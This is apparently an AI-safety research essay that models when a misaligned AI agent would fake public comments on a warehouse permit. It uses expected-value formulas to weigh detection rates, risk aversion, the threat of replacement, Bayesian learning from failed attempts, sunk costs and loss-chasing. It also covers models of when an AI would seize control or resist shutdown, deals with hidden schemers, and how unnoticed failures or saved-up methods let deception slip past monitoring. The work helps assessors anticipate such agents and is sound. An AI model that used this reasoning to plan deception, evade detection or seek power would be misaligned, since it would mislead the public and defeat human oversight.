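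How much this matters to the agent depends on its goal. An agent whose only goal is to get one warehouse approved loses nothing if the company retrains the model after the permit is granted. An agent with aims beyond the permit could no longer pursue them in any town, even though only one comment had failed.

### When a larger campaign is no riskier

A small attempt can be more likely to be caught than a large one when the target has local knowledge. If a fake resident claims to live on a street of twelve houses and the councillor knows everyone there, the chance of detecting that one comment might be 20%. That is about twice the risk of running 100 accounts in a city where each has a 0.1% chance of exposure.

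Large campaigns can also be harder to spot when many real people are posting. Ten fake comments stand out more among 12 than among 2,000. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real grassroots activity also often comes in sudden bursts, which makes it hard to tell from a coordinated campaign. The Telegram results only partly support this. During the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, when channels posted far more than usual, the detector that compared wording became less accurate, but the one that compared meaning still found every campaign that pushed its message often.

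A successful campaign becomes somewhat harder to identify because the people it persuades can be mistaken for its members. In the Telegram simulation, ordinary channels that saw the campaign's claims began repeating them, and the detector then flagged some of those channels as members. If the fake residents persuade real ones, an investigation may flag both, and the real residents can prove that they are real.

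The strongest point against relying on detection is that it can come too late. Hagen argues that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, so later exposure doesn't mean that they failed. Schroeder and colleagues make a similar point about harassment, where the target may already have left public life by the time a monitoring team recognises an AI campaign. Suppose the permit agent runs 100 accounts, each with a 0.1% chance of exposure per week. The risk that at least one account is exposed is more than 99% over a year, but if the council votes two weeks after the comments arrive, the risk before the vote is only 18%. The lower figure is the one that matters to the agent, unless the council can reopen its decision.

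### Counting only the campaigns that were caught

Nobody can count the campaigns that escaped notice, and this distorts almost every estimate. Suppose operators run 1,000 campaigns with one account each, 100 with ten accounts each and 10 with a hundred accounts each, and every campaign has a 1% chance of being detected.

| Size of effort | Number run | Expected number caught | Share of all efforts | Share of those caught |
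|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 account | 1,000 | 10 | 90% | 39% |
| 10 accounts | 100 | 9.6 | 9% | 37% |
| 100 accounts | 10 | 6.3 | 0.9% | 24% |

An assessor who studied only the exposed cases would conclude that a quarter of operators choose large campaigns, when fewer than one in a hundred do. The assessor also couldn't work out the detection rate from these cases, because ten exposed single accounts could come from 1,000 attempts at a rate of 1% or from 10,000 at a rate of 0.1%. A campaign of 100 accounts would have a 63% risk of being caught at the first rate and a 9.5% risk at the second.

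The same bias affects detectors. Many studies use accounts that platforms have removed as their examples of manipulation, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that such labels are incomplete and skewed toward what platforms already know how to find. A detector can score very well on those accounts and still miss an entire kind of campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis solved the counting problem by planting a known number of campaigns in real data, though these may not resemble what an AI agent would do.

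Another way to estimate the missing cases is to compare two independent lists. If a platform finds 20 campaigns, an AI company finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists, the company found half of the platform's cases. If it also found half of all campaigns, there were 60 in total, and both organisations missed 20. This estimate is too low if both often miss the same quiet campaigns, or if they share tips, since sharing tips puts more cases on both lists.

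## Working out which size of campaign pays

An assessor who has estimated the results, the cost and the risk of exposure for each size of campaign can combine them in one formula:

value = (1 − d) × p × benefit − d × loss − cost

Here p is how much the campaign raises the chance of approval if nobody discovers it, and d is the chance that somebody does. The numbers for the permit are invented. Approval is worth 100 to the agent. If the council discovers the fake residents, it refuses the permit. The agent then loses the 40% chance it started with, which was worth 40, and suffers other damage worth 10, for a total loss of 50. Doing nothing scores zero, so a campaign is worth running only if it scores above zero.

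| | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Percentage points added, gradual response | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Percentage points added, S-shaped response | 0.1 | 2 | 60 |
| Risk of exposure at 1% per account | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Risk of exposure at 0.1% per account | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

The S-shaped response allows the largest possible gain, because adding 60 points to the 40% chance of approval would make approval certain. The gradual response flattens early. The first account adds one point, while those between the tenth and the hundredth add about 0.11 points each.

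The formula covers only part of what Carlsmith's tempted employee had to weigh. It leaves out any dislike the agent has for what it would have to do along the way, and it assumes that the best honest option is to do nothing. Including that dislike, or a better honest option, can change the answer.

### Four cases

For one account with a gradual response and a detection rate of 1%, the value is 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 − 0.01 × 50 − 0.1 = 0.39. The same method gives the other values in the table.

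| Response and detection rate per account | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, 1% | 0.39 | −0.76 | −29.2 | 1 account |
| S-shaped, 1% | −0.50 | −3.5 | −12.7 | Nothing |
| Gradual, 0.1% | 0.85 | 3.95 | 5.8 | 100 accounts |
| S-shaped, 0.1% | −0.05 | 0.98 | 46.5 | 100 accounts |

One account never achieves much, scoring at most 0.85, for an agent that values a permit at 100. Yet the best option is sometimes to do nothing, sometimes to use one account and sometimes to use a hundred, so a weak return on a small attempt doesn't by itself determine which option is best.

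Increasing returns aren't necessary for a large campaign either. With a gradual response, each added account achieves less than the one before, but at a detection rate of 0.1% the agent still does best with all hundred. A simpler case shows why. If every account adds the same amount and costs nothing, the best size is roughly

1 / (detection rate per account) − loss / (gain per account)

Suppose each account adds 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 to the agent. With a loss of 50, the second term is 250. At a detection rate of 0.1%, the first term is 1,000, so the best campaign size is 750 accounts and the agent uses all it has. At 0.35% the best size is about 35 accounts, and at 1% it is zero. The response is linear in all three cases, so the detection rate alone moves the agent from a large campaign to none.

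### Why an S-shaped response leaves nothing or a large campaign

With a gradual response, the best campaign shrinks in steps as detection improves. Of the three sizes, 100 accounts is best up to a detection rate of about 0.14% per account, ten is best up to about 0.75%, and one is best up to about 1.8%. Above that, doing nothing is best. With an S-shaped response, 100 accounts is best up to about 0.73%, and doing nothing is best above that. In the S-shaped case, a council that raised its detection rate from 0.1% to 0.7% would still face 100 accounts, but raising it slightly further would remove them all.

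This is because each account on the lower part of an S-shaped curve brings in more than the last. If the next account is worth its cost, the one after it is worth even more, so the agent shouldn't stop there. If the next account isn't worth its cost, the previous one was worth even less, so the agent should drop that one too, and so on back to zero. Berger and Weinberg's *Concave or S-Shaped Sales Response to Advertising* reaches the equivalent result for companies. The most profitable advertising budget always lies on the concave part of the curve, where each extra dollar brings in less than the one before.

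They add that a company may not need to find out whether its curve is S-shaped. That is reasonable advice for a company that will advertise anyway. An assessor does need to know, because a small campaign might give some warning but is the best choice only if the response is gradual.

The argument also assumes that each new account adds no more expense or risk than the last. If investigators can compare accounts, so that each new one adds more risk, the agent may have a reason to stop partway up the steep section. "Large" only means past the steep section, so two fake residents would count as a large campaign in a town where two people speaking up is enough to get the others talking.

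Most of the evidence for such thresholds comes from advertising, and it is indirect. In *The Shape of Advertising Response Functions Revisited*, Vakratsas, Feinberg and colleagues (2004) fitted a model in which advertising either works or has no effect, depending partly on how much of it there is. They compared it with several alternatives and found strong signs of a threshold. Nobody can observe the threshold directly, because companies learn by early trial and error which budgets work and then keep to them. Many studies also cover mature products whose budgets are already above the threshold. A study of long-running influence campaigns would have the same bias, since operators whose campaigns were too small to work may have given up. This evidence does not show whether fake residents face a threshold, but it does show that failing to observe one is weak evidence that none exists.

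### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one thing about the permit agent and leaves everything else alone.

| What changes | Gradual, 1% | S-shaped, 1% | Gradual, 0.1% | S-shaped, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| The agent dislikes risk | 1 | Nothing | 10 | 100 |
| It can have an honest deal worth 8 instead | Deal | Deal | Deal | 100 |
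| Approval is only 15% likely without a campaign | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Its developer may replace it before a large campaign is ready | 1 | Nothing | 10 | 100 |
| It minds each fake resident, by 0.5 | Nothing | Nothing | 1 | Nothing |
| It minds deceiving anyone at all, by 5 | Nothing | Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| It has another harmful method worth 11 | Other method | Other method | Other method | 100 |

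Under an S-shaped response, neither one account nor ten is ever the best choice. The "nothing or large" result therefore holds under every change, although in some rows another course of action replaces doing nothing. The best choice varies much more under the gradual response. At a detection rate of 0.1%, it can be one account, ten, a hundred, an honest deal or some other method.

### Aversion to risk

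A risk-averse agent will accept a smaller certain gain over a gamble with a higher average. One standard model gives an amount x the value u(x) = −e^(−αx), where a larger α means a stronger dislike of risk. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with α = 0.01 per dollar. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the average of e^(−αx) is 0.684, and −100 × ln 0.684 is about 38, so the agent values the gamble the same as a sure $38. It therefore takes the gamble over a sure $37 but declines it for a sure $39.

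The table uses a stronger risk aversion, α = 0.02, which makes a 50% chance of 100 worth only as much as a certain 28. That changes one case out of four, cutting the gradual campaign at low detection from 100 accounts to ten. It doesn't discourage the S-shaped campaign, because doing nothing is also a gamble. An agent has a 60% chance of ending up without a permit if it does nothing, but only a 9.5% chance if it runs the campaign. Its preference for the campaign over doing nothing rises slightly, from 46.5 to 47.4. Caution alone can therefore shrink a campaign whose extra accounts have little effect, but it does little to stop one that makes approval very likely, unless the agent has a safe alternative.

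Recent models don't show much caution anyway. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure 5 to 15 tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 as worth 9.3 and GPT-5.6 as worth 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral on this test. Claude Opus 5, an exception, was more cautious, but its answers shifted by up to 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the choices together or separately. Claude Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused.

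All the gambles had even odds, but the permit agent has to weigh a 0.1% risk against a much larger prize, and people treat very small probabilities differently from even ones. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent. Their results are a reason not to assume that an agent will be cautious, but they are weak evidence about what it would do in a consultation.

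### A good outcome available by cooperating

A safe alternative matters most when the agent dislikes risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes this point about misaligned AIs, whose goals are not the ones their developers intended. If a risk-neutral AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, nobody can buy its cooperation for less than half the universe. A risk-averse AI with α = 0.01 would settle for about $394, or some 10 cents a day, even if it thought the chance of being paid was only 51%. It would accept because it considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion, so no payment would be enough if it were almost certain to win.

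The permit is a much smaller prize, so an agent would give up its campaign for a modest guaranteed reward, whether or not it is risk-averse. With an S-shaped response and a detection rate of 0.1%, a risk-neutral agent would accept 87, and the risk-averse agent in the table would accept 69.

Too much risk aversion can also lead an agent to misbehave, when a small theft is a safer bet than cooperating. Forethought gives the example of an agent that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01 it cooperates, but with a high enough α it steals. Similarly, the risk-averse permit agent facing a gradual response still runs ten fake accounts, though not a hundred.

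The honest deal in the table raises the chance of approval by 10 points and subtracts 2 from the agent's payoff. For example, the developer could redesign the lorry entrance if the residents' association drops its objection. The agent takes the deal in three of the four cases, but only because it has to choose between the deal and posting fake comments. If it can do both, it goes back to its original choices about fake comments in all four cases. Exposure now subtracts 60 instead of 50, which is too small a change to alter those choices. So a good alternative has to be conditional on the agent's good behaviour, and somebody has to be able to check that behaviour.

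Training might produce the risk aversion that cheap deals rely on, though not reliably. Dhoot and colleagues wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as if those descriptions were always in their prompts. Both Gemma models took on the character almost completely and both Qwen models much less so, although all four could play it when told to. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down gambles it should have accepted. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests whether caution that a Qwen model learned at low stakes carries over to enormous ones. Forethought describes the carry-over as substantial but imperfect. Nobody can safely test whether the caution would hold if an AI had a real chance of taking over.

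### Expecting to be replaced

Two kinds of impatience can have opposite effects on an agent's choice. An agent that cares little about rewards that arrive late will find a slow campaign less attractive, while one that cares about the future but expects to have no part in it will find waiting less attractive.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) includes both in one model. In each period, an AI earns a reward r and humans shut it down with probability s. The AI can end that threat by seizing control, at a one-off cost C. The discount factor γ is the weight the AI gives to the next period's reward relative to this one's.

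value of cooperating = r / (1 − γ(1 − s))

value of seizing control = γr / (1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, cooperating is worth about 50r and seizing control is worth 99r − C, so the AI seizes control if the cost C is below about 49r. If γ is below about 0.91, it cooperates even when C is zero. The model's main weakness is that it assumes the attempt always succeeds. If failure left the AI with nothing, it would need about a 51% chance of success to justify an attempt even when C is zero.

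Two forum posts consider what an AI would do with worse odds than that. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* argues that a model may gamble if it expects its developers to replace it soon with one that has different values, because it would gain almost nothing by waiting. If its successors are likely to share some of its values, it does better to wait. *Can the AI afford to wait* weighs the better odds that come with waiting against the risk of losing the chance altogether. If an agent's chance of success grows by a tenth each month, it should keep waiting as long as its monthly risk of replacement is below about 9%. A commenter on that post doubts that early systems would reason so carefully and expects some to act too soon.

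The permit agent faces the same pressure if its developer is about to hand the project to a less committed agent, leaving only a 15% chance of approval without a campaign. The agent then loses 25 instead of 50 if it is exposed, because it has less left to lose. With an S-shaped response and a detection rate of 1%, the value of 100 accounts rises from −12.7 to 3.1, and the agent goes from doing nothing to running the largest campaign. No other change in the table has this effect. Assessors should therefore look closely at agents whose projects are already failing.

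The developer may also replace the agent before a large campaign is ready. Suppose 100 accounts take ten weeks to build, ten take one week and a single account takes no time, and each week there is a 5% chance that the developer replaces the agent. A campaign of 100 accounts then has a 60% chance of starting. With a gradual response and a detection rate of 0.1%, its value drops to 2.3, and ten accounts become the better choice, with a value of 3.7.

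Expecting to be replaced can even make an agent more cooperative. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses misaligned AIs that hide their aims but have less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting influence. More capable successors will soon make such an AI obsolete, and it can't easily arrange for them to share its goals or reward it for its help. Its best option may be a deal with humans, if it trusts them to honour the deal. That trust is hard to build because humans control most of what the AI sees and have made false offers in tests.

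An agent's patience is hard to estimate. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later, and most models' choices didn't fit any consistent discount rate. The training by Dhoot and colleagues had the side effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. A developer that makes an agent more cautious could therefore make it less patient without intending to.

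### Other goals and other methods

Thorstad's objection was that agents have several goals and needn't sacrifice the rest to achieve one. In the formula, a dislike of deceiving people lowers a campaign's value. If the dislike subtracts 0.5 for each fake resident, the hundred-account campaign loses 50 and is no longer worthwhile in any of the four cases. If it instead acts as a set-up cost, subtracting 5 from any deceptive campaign whatever its size, the agent gives up every small campaign but still runs the large one when the detection rate is 0.1%. An agent that refuses to post one fake comment for a trivial gain might still post a hundred for a large one, so its refusal is weak evidence that it would refuse a large campaign.

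Some current models may give such scruples little weight. Mikaelson and colleagues found that many leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, hardly changed their choices when a scenario involved legal or moral constraints, and treated the scenario as a purely numerical bet. This is worrying, although the models were answering hypothetical questions and not deceiving anyone.

The agent could also use a harmful method other than persuasion. The alternative in the table adds 30 points to the chance of approval, costs 1 and has a 10% risk of exposure, which would lose the agent 150. Tampering with the record of the consultation might have a profile like this. The value is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 150 − 1 = 11. This alternative is worth more than any number of fake accounts in three of the four cases, including the S-shaped case at 1%, where the agent would do nothing according to the first calculation.

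Methods that take fewer resources can also be harmless, such as inviting real supporters to write in. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* similarly argues that an agent weaker than the rest of the world combined has other ways to pursue its goals, and would probably consider them before attempting a risky takeover.

### Finding the guess that decides the answer

An assessor can test a conclusion by finding how far each number can move before the best choice changes. The limits below are for the S-shaped response at a detection rate of 0.1%, where 100 accounts scored 46.5.

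| Estimate | Figure used | The agent drops the 100-account campaign if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Points that 100 accounts add | 60 | Below about 10 |
| Detection rate per account | 0.1% | Above about 0.73% |
| Loss on exposure | 50 | Above about 540 |
| Cost of 100 accounts | 3 | Above about 49 |

The assessor needs to compare each of these limits with the uncertainty in the corresponding estimate. The loss would have to be about 11 times as large to change the answer, and the cost about 16 times, so rough guesses are good enough for both. The detection rate matters more, because plausible figures run from 0.1% to 1% and its limit falls within that range.

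The least certain estimate is the number of points that 100 accounts add. Nobody has measured it for a consultation, and Eady and colleagues' best estimate for the far larger Russian operation of 2016 was close to zero. If 100 accounts added 1 point, the campaign would be worth −6.9. So once the assessor has good evidence that detection is weak, the conclusion that the agent will run a large campaign depends almost entirely on the guess that the curve has a steep part that the agent can reach.

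The best campaign size can therefore depend on a single guess even when its margin is large, and on several when the margin is small. With a gradual response at the same detection rate, 100 accounts beat ten by only 1.9. Raising the detection rate from 0.1% to 0.14% reverses the order, so an assessor in that case should report a range of sizes.

The agent also doesn't know the shape of the curve. Suppose it thinks the response is either S-shaped or flat, where flat means fake comments have no effect. At a detection rate of 0.1%, running 100 accounts is worthwhile if the agent thinks there is more than about a 14% chance that the curve is S-shaped. An agent that believes large campaigns probably don't work can therefore still have reason to run one. At a detection rate of 1%, the campaign isn't worth running even if the agent is certain the curve is S-shaped.

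## What a failed small attempt should tell the agent

An agent that doubts whether fake comments work can learn something from trying them. How much it learns from a failure depends on how surprising that failure would be under each possibility it is considering. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

new weight = old weight × chance of failing if the hypothesis is true / overall chance of failing

Suppose the agent handles permits in one town after another, and the response has the same shape in each. An attempt succeeds if it wins a permit the council would otherwise have refused, and we assume for now that the agent can tell when this has happened. The agent considers three hypotheses, with the success rates used earlier.

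| Chance of success | Gradual response | S-shaped response | Nothing works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 accounts | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| 100 accounts | 15% | 60% | 0% |

A doubtful agent might start with weights of 50%, 20% and 30% on these hypotheses. A failure with ten accounts multiplies the weights by 0.95, 0.98 and 1, and the agent then rescales them to total 100%. A confident agent is sure that fake comments work and is unsure only about the shape, so it starts at 70%, 30% and 0%.

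| | Gradual | S-shaped | Nothing works | Estimated chance that 100 accounts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful agent, at the start | 50% | 20% | 30% | 19.5% |
| After 1 failure | 49% | 20% | 31% | 19.4% |
| After 20 failures | 29% | 22% | 49% | 17.5% |
| Confident agent, at the start | 70% | 30% | 0% | 28.5% |
| After 20 failures | 56% | 44% | 0% | 35% |

One failure changes almost nothing, because an attempt with ten accounts nearly always fails whichever hypothesis is true. Twenty failures are strong evidence against the gradual response, and their effect on the agent's view of a large campaign depends on which hypothesis becomes more probable instead. The doubtful agent shifts most of the probability to "nothing works", so a large campaign looks slightly worse to it than before. The confident agent has already ruled that out and can only shift the probability to the S-shaped response,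 so each failure makes a large campaign look better.

Real agents would learn more slowly than this. The council approves 40% of permits anyway, so an agent that sees only the decisions can't tell which approvals it caused. Over twenty consultations it should expect 9 approvals if the response is gradual, 8.4 if it is S-shaped and 8 if nothing works, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 2. Twenty refusals from one planning officer for the same fixed reason would be even less informative, because they amount to a single observation.

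### When failure favours a larger campaign

A change in belief matters only if it changes what the agent does. At a detection rate of 0.45% per account, the value formula from the permit case gives these results.

| | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful agent, at the start | 0.2 | 0.1 | −8.7 | 1 account |
| After 20 failures | −0.01 | −0.9 | −10.0 | Nothing |
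| Confident agent, at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | −3.0 | 10 accounts |
| After 20 failures | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 100 accounts |

After the same twenty failures, one agent gives up and the other runs its largest campaign, because only the second was fairly sure at the start that something works. If an agent has the confident agent's 7:3 ratio between the two curves, twenty failures raise its estimate for the large campaign only if it initially put the chance that nothing works below about 19%.

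Changing the decision takes much more certainty than that. If the confident agent had initially seen even a 1% chance that nothing works, ten accounts would still narrowly beat a hundred after twenty failures. The switch also happens only at detection rates between about 0.36% and 0.46%. Below that range, the agent would have chosen a hundred accounts from the start, and above it, a hundred isn't the best choice even after the failures.

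Few agents would get that far anyway. Twenty attempts with ten accounts each put 200 accounts at risk, and if each account has a 0.45% chance of being caught, only about 41% of agents would get through all twenty uncaught. By the confident agent's own estimates, fewer than half of those would have had no success by then, which leaves about 18% of the agents that started. Inference alone could therefore lead an agent to escalate, but in this example that requires an unusual combination of beliefs, detection rate and luck.

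If an agent gives no weight to the possibility that nothing works, no number of failures can convince it of that. After a hundred failures in a row, it would still put the large campaign's chance of success at 56%, though most people would have concluded long before then that fake comments don't work.

Milder overconfidence is common in language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, with tasks chosen so that each model could do about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances, even after seeing its earlier results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts, which is the right proportion, while GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many as before and made no profit. The models chose roughly rationally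 given their estimates, so their mistakes came from the estimates.

These models are old, and confidence about writing code may not carry over to persuading a council. But this is the pattern to worry about here. Suppose the evidence supports the doubtful agent's weights, but an overconfident agent uses the confident agent's. After twenty failures, it would value the large campaign at 1.1, when the campaign is really worth −10.

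An agent's beliefs can also change without changing its decisions. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave learners a stream of data that mostly fitted a simple rule and let them pay to consider a richer family of rules. In the exact solution, the richer family usually becomes the more probable explanation long before it is worth paying for, because the gain over the remaining rounds has to exceed the price. An assessor therefore can't predict an agent's next move from its beliefs about the curve. The confident agent, for example, chooses a hundred accounts while it still thinks the S-shaped response is less likely than the gradual one.

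Li and colleagues also tested language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models' predictions shifted after failures, but their decisions stayed the same when the history was their only information. These models are small, and longer reasoning helped them weigh a gain that the researchers had stated. Still, an agent that persists after failing may not have inferred anything from the failure.

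### Quiet failures and noticed ones

Failure can also change the agent's situation, depending on whether anyone notices it.

After a quiet failure, the comments sit in the council's files and nobody suspects them. The agent gains evidence that the detection rate is low, while the defenders learn nothing. Suppose the doubtful agent starts out thinking that detection rates of 0.1% and 1% per account are equally likely. Over twenty attempts, the chance that all 200 accounts escape notice is 82% at the lower rate and 13% at the higher one. After twenty quiet failures, the agent should therefore put 86% probability on the lower rate.

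That lowers its estimate of the risk of running a hundred accounts from 36% to 17%. The value of the large campaign rises from −8.8 to 2.9, making it the best choice, even though the agent now thinks it slightly less likely to work. So the agent needs to be fairly sure something works only when it already knows the detection rate. When it doesn't, a run of unnoticed failures can push even a doubtful agent toward a large campaign, because they suggest that nobody is checking. I think this is the more realistic of the two routes, since it doesn't require near-certainty about anything.

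A failure that gets noticed has the opposite effect. If the council finds one fake resident, it has reason to check the next batch of comments more carefully. For the confident agent after its twenty failures, raising the detection rate from 0.45% to 0.6% would cut the value of a hundred accounts from 1.1 to −6.4.

Planners have long faced this problem with methods that work only while nobody knows about them. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, asked when a government should risk revealing a double agent or a cracked code, and when it should save it for something more important. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to attacks on computer systems, using two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that a method still works next period if its owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it still works if the owner waits. If T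 is the lowest stakes at which the owner will act, the method is worth

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

where s is what is at stake this period, G(T) is the average gain when the owner acts, and w is the weight on next period's gains.

In their illustration, a die roll sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. If a method has an 80% chance of surviving a year unused but only a 10% chance if used, its owner does best to wait for a 3 or higher. If using the method doesn't lower its chance of survival, the owner should use it every year. Rare but very large stakes favour waiting longer. When the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the method that rarely survives use should wait until the stakes reach 16.

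By this reasoning, an agent whose method of deception stops working once exposed has a motive to avoid small attempts. If one exposed comment would teach every council how to recognise its fake residents, the agent should save them for a permit worth the risk. An absence of small failures would then not be reassuring. If the method keeps working after use, or the permits are all worth about the same, the agent has no such reason to wait and should leave a trail of small attempts.

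The comparison with computer attacks has limits. Attackers can't use a software flaw once the target repairs it, but a council that has heard of fake comments may still miss the next ones. The owner in the model also knows both probabilities in advance, whereas an agent that doesn't know how vigilant the councils are may have to find out by trying.

### Small attempts as pilots

An agent may make small attempts mainly to learn from them. If the doubtful agent knew for certain which hypothesis was true before choosing, its expected value at a detection rate of 0.45% would rise from 0.2 to 4.5, because it would use ten accounts if the response was gradual, a hundred if it was S-shaped and none if nothing worked. It therefore has a strong incentive to run an informative pilot.

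A single attempt with ten accounts doesn't help the agent decide whether to run a campaign with a hundred. The larger campaign's value is −8.8 if the attempt fails and −7.6 if it succeeds, so the agent wouldn't run it in either case. In the problem Li and colleagues studied, waiting for one more observation likewise had value only when the competing explanations predicted different results.

A successful pilot can even be evidence against scaling up. Ten accounts succeed more often if the response is gradual, but a hundred accounts do relatively badly in that case. After one small success, the confident agent would therefore lower its estimate for the large campaign from 28.5% to 21.6%.

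The agent would learn more by watching for an outcome whose likelihood differs sharply between the hypotheses, such as whether real residents start to write in after the fake ones do. It could also study, without deceiving anyone, how councils voted in past consultations that drew many comments or few. For an assessor, an agent that records how people react to its messages and compares the results across towns is a better warning sign than one that simply fails and tries again. If copies of one model could share their results, one failure in each of twenty towns would give them the same evidence as twenty failures in one town.

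What the agent learns can go out of date. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* models an attacker who gradually learns which computers on a network are real and which are decoys. The attacker's chance of telling them apart after time t is 1 − e^(−κt), where κ is the speed of learning. At a κ of 0.1 per week, ten weeks of probing gives a 63% chance, but the chance falls back to zero whenever the defender rearranges the network. Similarly, if a council changed how it checked comments between consultations, what the agent had learned about detection would go out of date, though not what it had learned about the councillors.

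Learning from failure also doesn't have to lead to something larger. *Rebel Tactics* models mathematically how rebel groups choose between conventional war, irregular violence and withdrawal. In the model, defeats that show a group's weakness and shrink its support can increase irregular violence, because the group can no longer fight a conventional war. Groups also continue irregular campaigns that are no longer worthwhile in the short term, since conditions may improve and stopping would give up the chance to benefit. Similarly, the permit agent might switch to another harmful method, or make a long series of small attempts that never grows.

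### Sunk costs

So far the agent has weighed only the future consequences of its choices. People often seem to escalate for other reasons, and models trained on human writing might learn to do the same.

The best-known explanation is the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people keep spending because of what they have already spent. By the end of twenty failed campaigns, the permit agent has spent 10 on accounts. No later choice can recover that money, so it should not affect how the agent values the next campaign.

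In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played executives dividing research money between two parts of a company. They committed the most to a part when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Staw called this escalating commitment, and the effect of personal responsibility suggests that the students were trying to justify their earlier choice. In a 1981 review, *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, Staw described how this becomes a cycle, because people can often hope to recover from a setback by committing still more.

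The experiment has a weak record of replication:

- *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports a failed attempt with 365 participants, who simply put more money into the more promising projects.
- Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had made the first investment.
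- FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the failure from 2021 and one mixed result from 2022.
- *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

The wider literature shows that sunk costs influence people, but this particular effect is too unreliable to assume in AI agents. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), a language model given Staw's task cut funding after losses when it decided alone, though pairs of equal peers nearly always escalated.

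Experience on one project can also make people more cautious on the next. In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (2026), Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester report two experiments with 302 innovation managers. Managers who had persisted with a project that failed expected to regret doing so again, and those less concerned with avoiding losses then escalated their commitment less. Managers who had dropped a project too early expected to regret quitting, and those most focused on gains escalated more. If agents behaved similarly, the main concern would be an agent that had abandoned a campaign and then seen a rival's succeed.

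An assessor also needs to be careful about calling escalation a fallacy, because past spending can rightly affect a decision by changing future costs. If the agent can reuse ten fake resident accounts from an earlier attempt, a hundred-account campaign is cheaper than it was, since the agent has to pay for only 90 more.

### Taking risks to win back losses

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) offers a different explanation. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who is already behind therefore has relatively little to fear from losing more and a lot to gain from breaking even.

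A simple version scores a loss of x as −√x and a gain of x as √x. Suppose the permit agent is 10 behind and can either stop there or take a gamble with a 45% chance of getting back to zero and a 55% chance of ending up 20 behind. On average the gamble leaves it 11 behind, which is worse than stopping, but the agent gambles because gambling scores −2.5 and stopping scores −3.2. If it had accepted the loss of 10 and measured from there, the same gamble would be a 45% chance of gaining 10 and a 55% chance of losing 10. That scores −0.3, against zero for stopping, so the agent would decline. Athenarium's *Prospect Theory* quotes Kahneman and Tversky's observation that someone who has not made peace with his losses will probably accept gambles he would otherwise refuse.

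The theory predicts that whether people take risks to avoid a loss depends partly on how likely the loss is. Athenarium reproduces Kahneman's summary, in which people gamble to avoid a 95% chance of losing $10,000 but pay to insure against a 5% chance of the same loss. A small risk of serious exposure is more like the second case, so it would make a person cautious.

How the agent responds to failure also depends on its reference point, which an assessor can't observe. An agent that treats each permit as a new job has no losses to win back, but one that keeps a running total may have many. It is easier to create an agent that keeps a running total by accident, for instance by showing it its record of refusals before each new task.

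### Gambling because the agent is already losing

A gamble can also be sensible for the one who makes it and bad for everyone else. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, modelled a leader who knows more about a war than the public does. The public can't judge whether the war was a good idea at the time, so it decides whether to keep the leader based on the result. That discourages reckless wars, but it also leads a losing leader to continue a war that a well-informed public would end, because stopping means removal, while fighting on offers some chance of staying in power.

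Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that the public's ignorance isn't necessary. In their model everyone has the same information, and a leader needs the support of more than half of n people to stay in office. If each person supports the leader with probability s, the leader's chance of survival is approximately

Φ[√n × (s − 1/2)]

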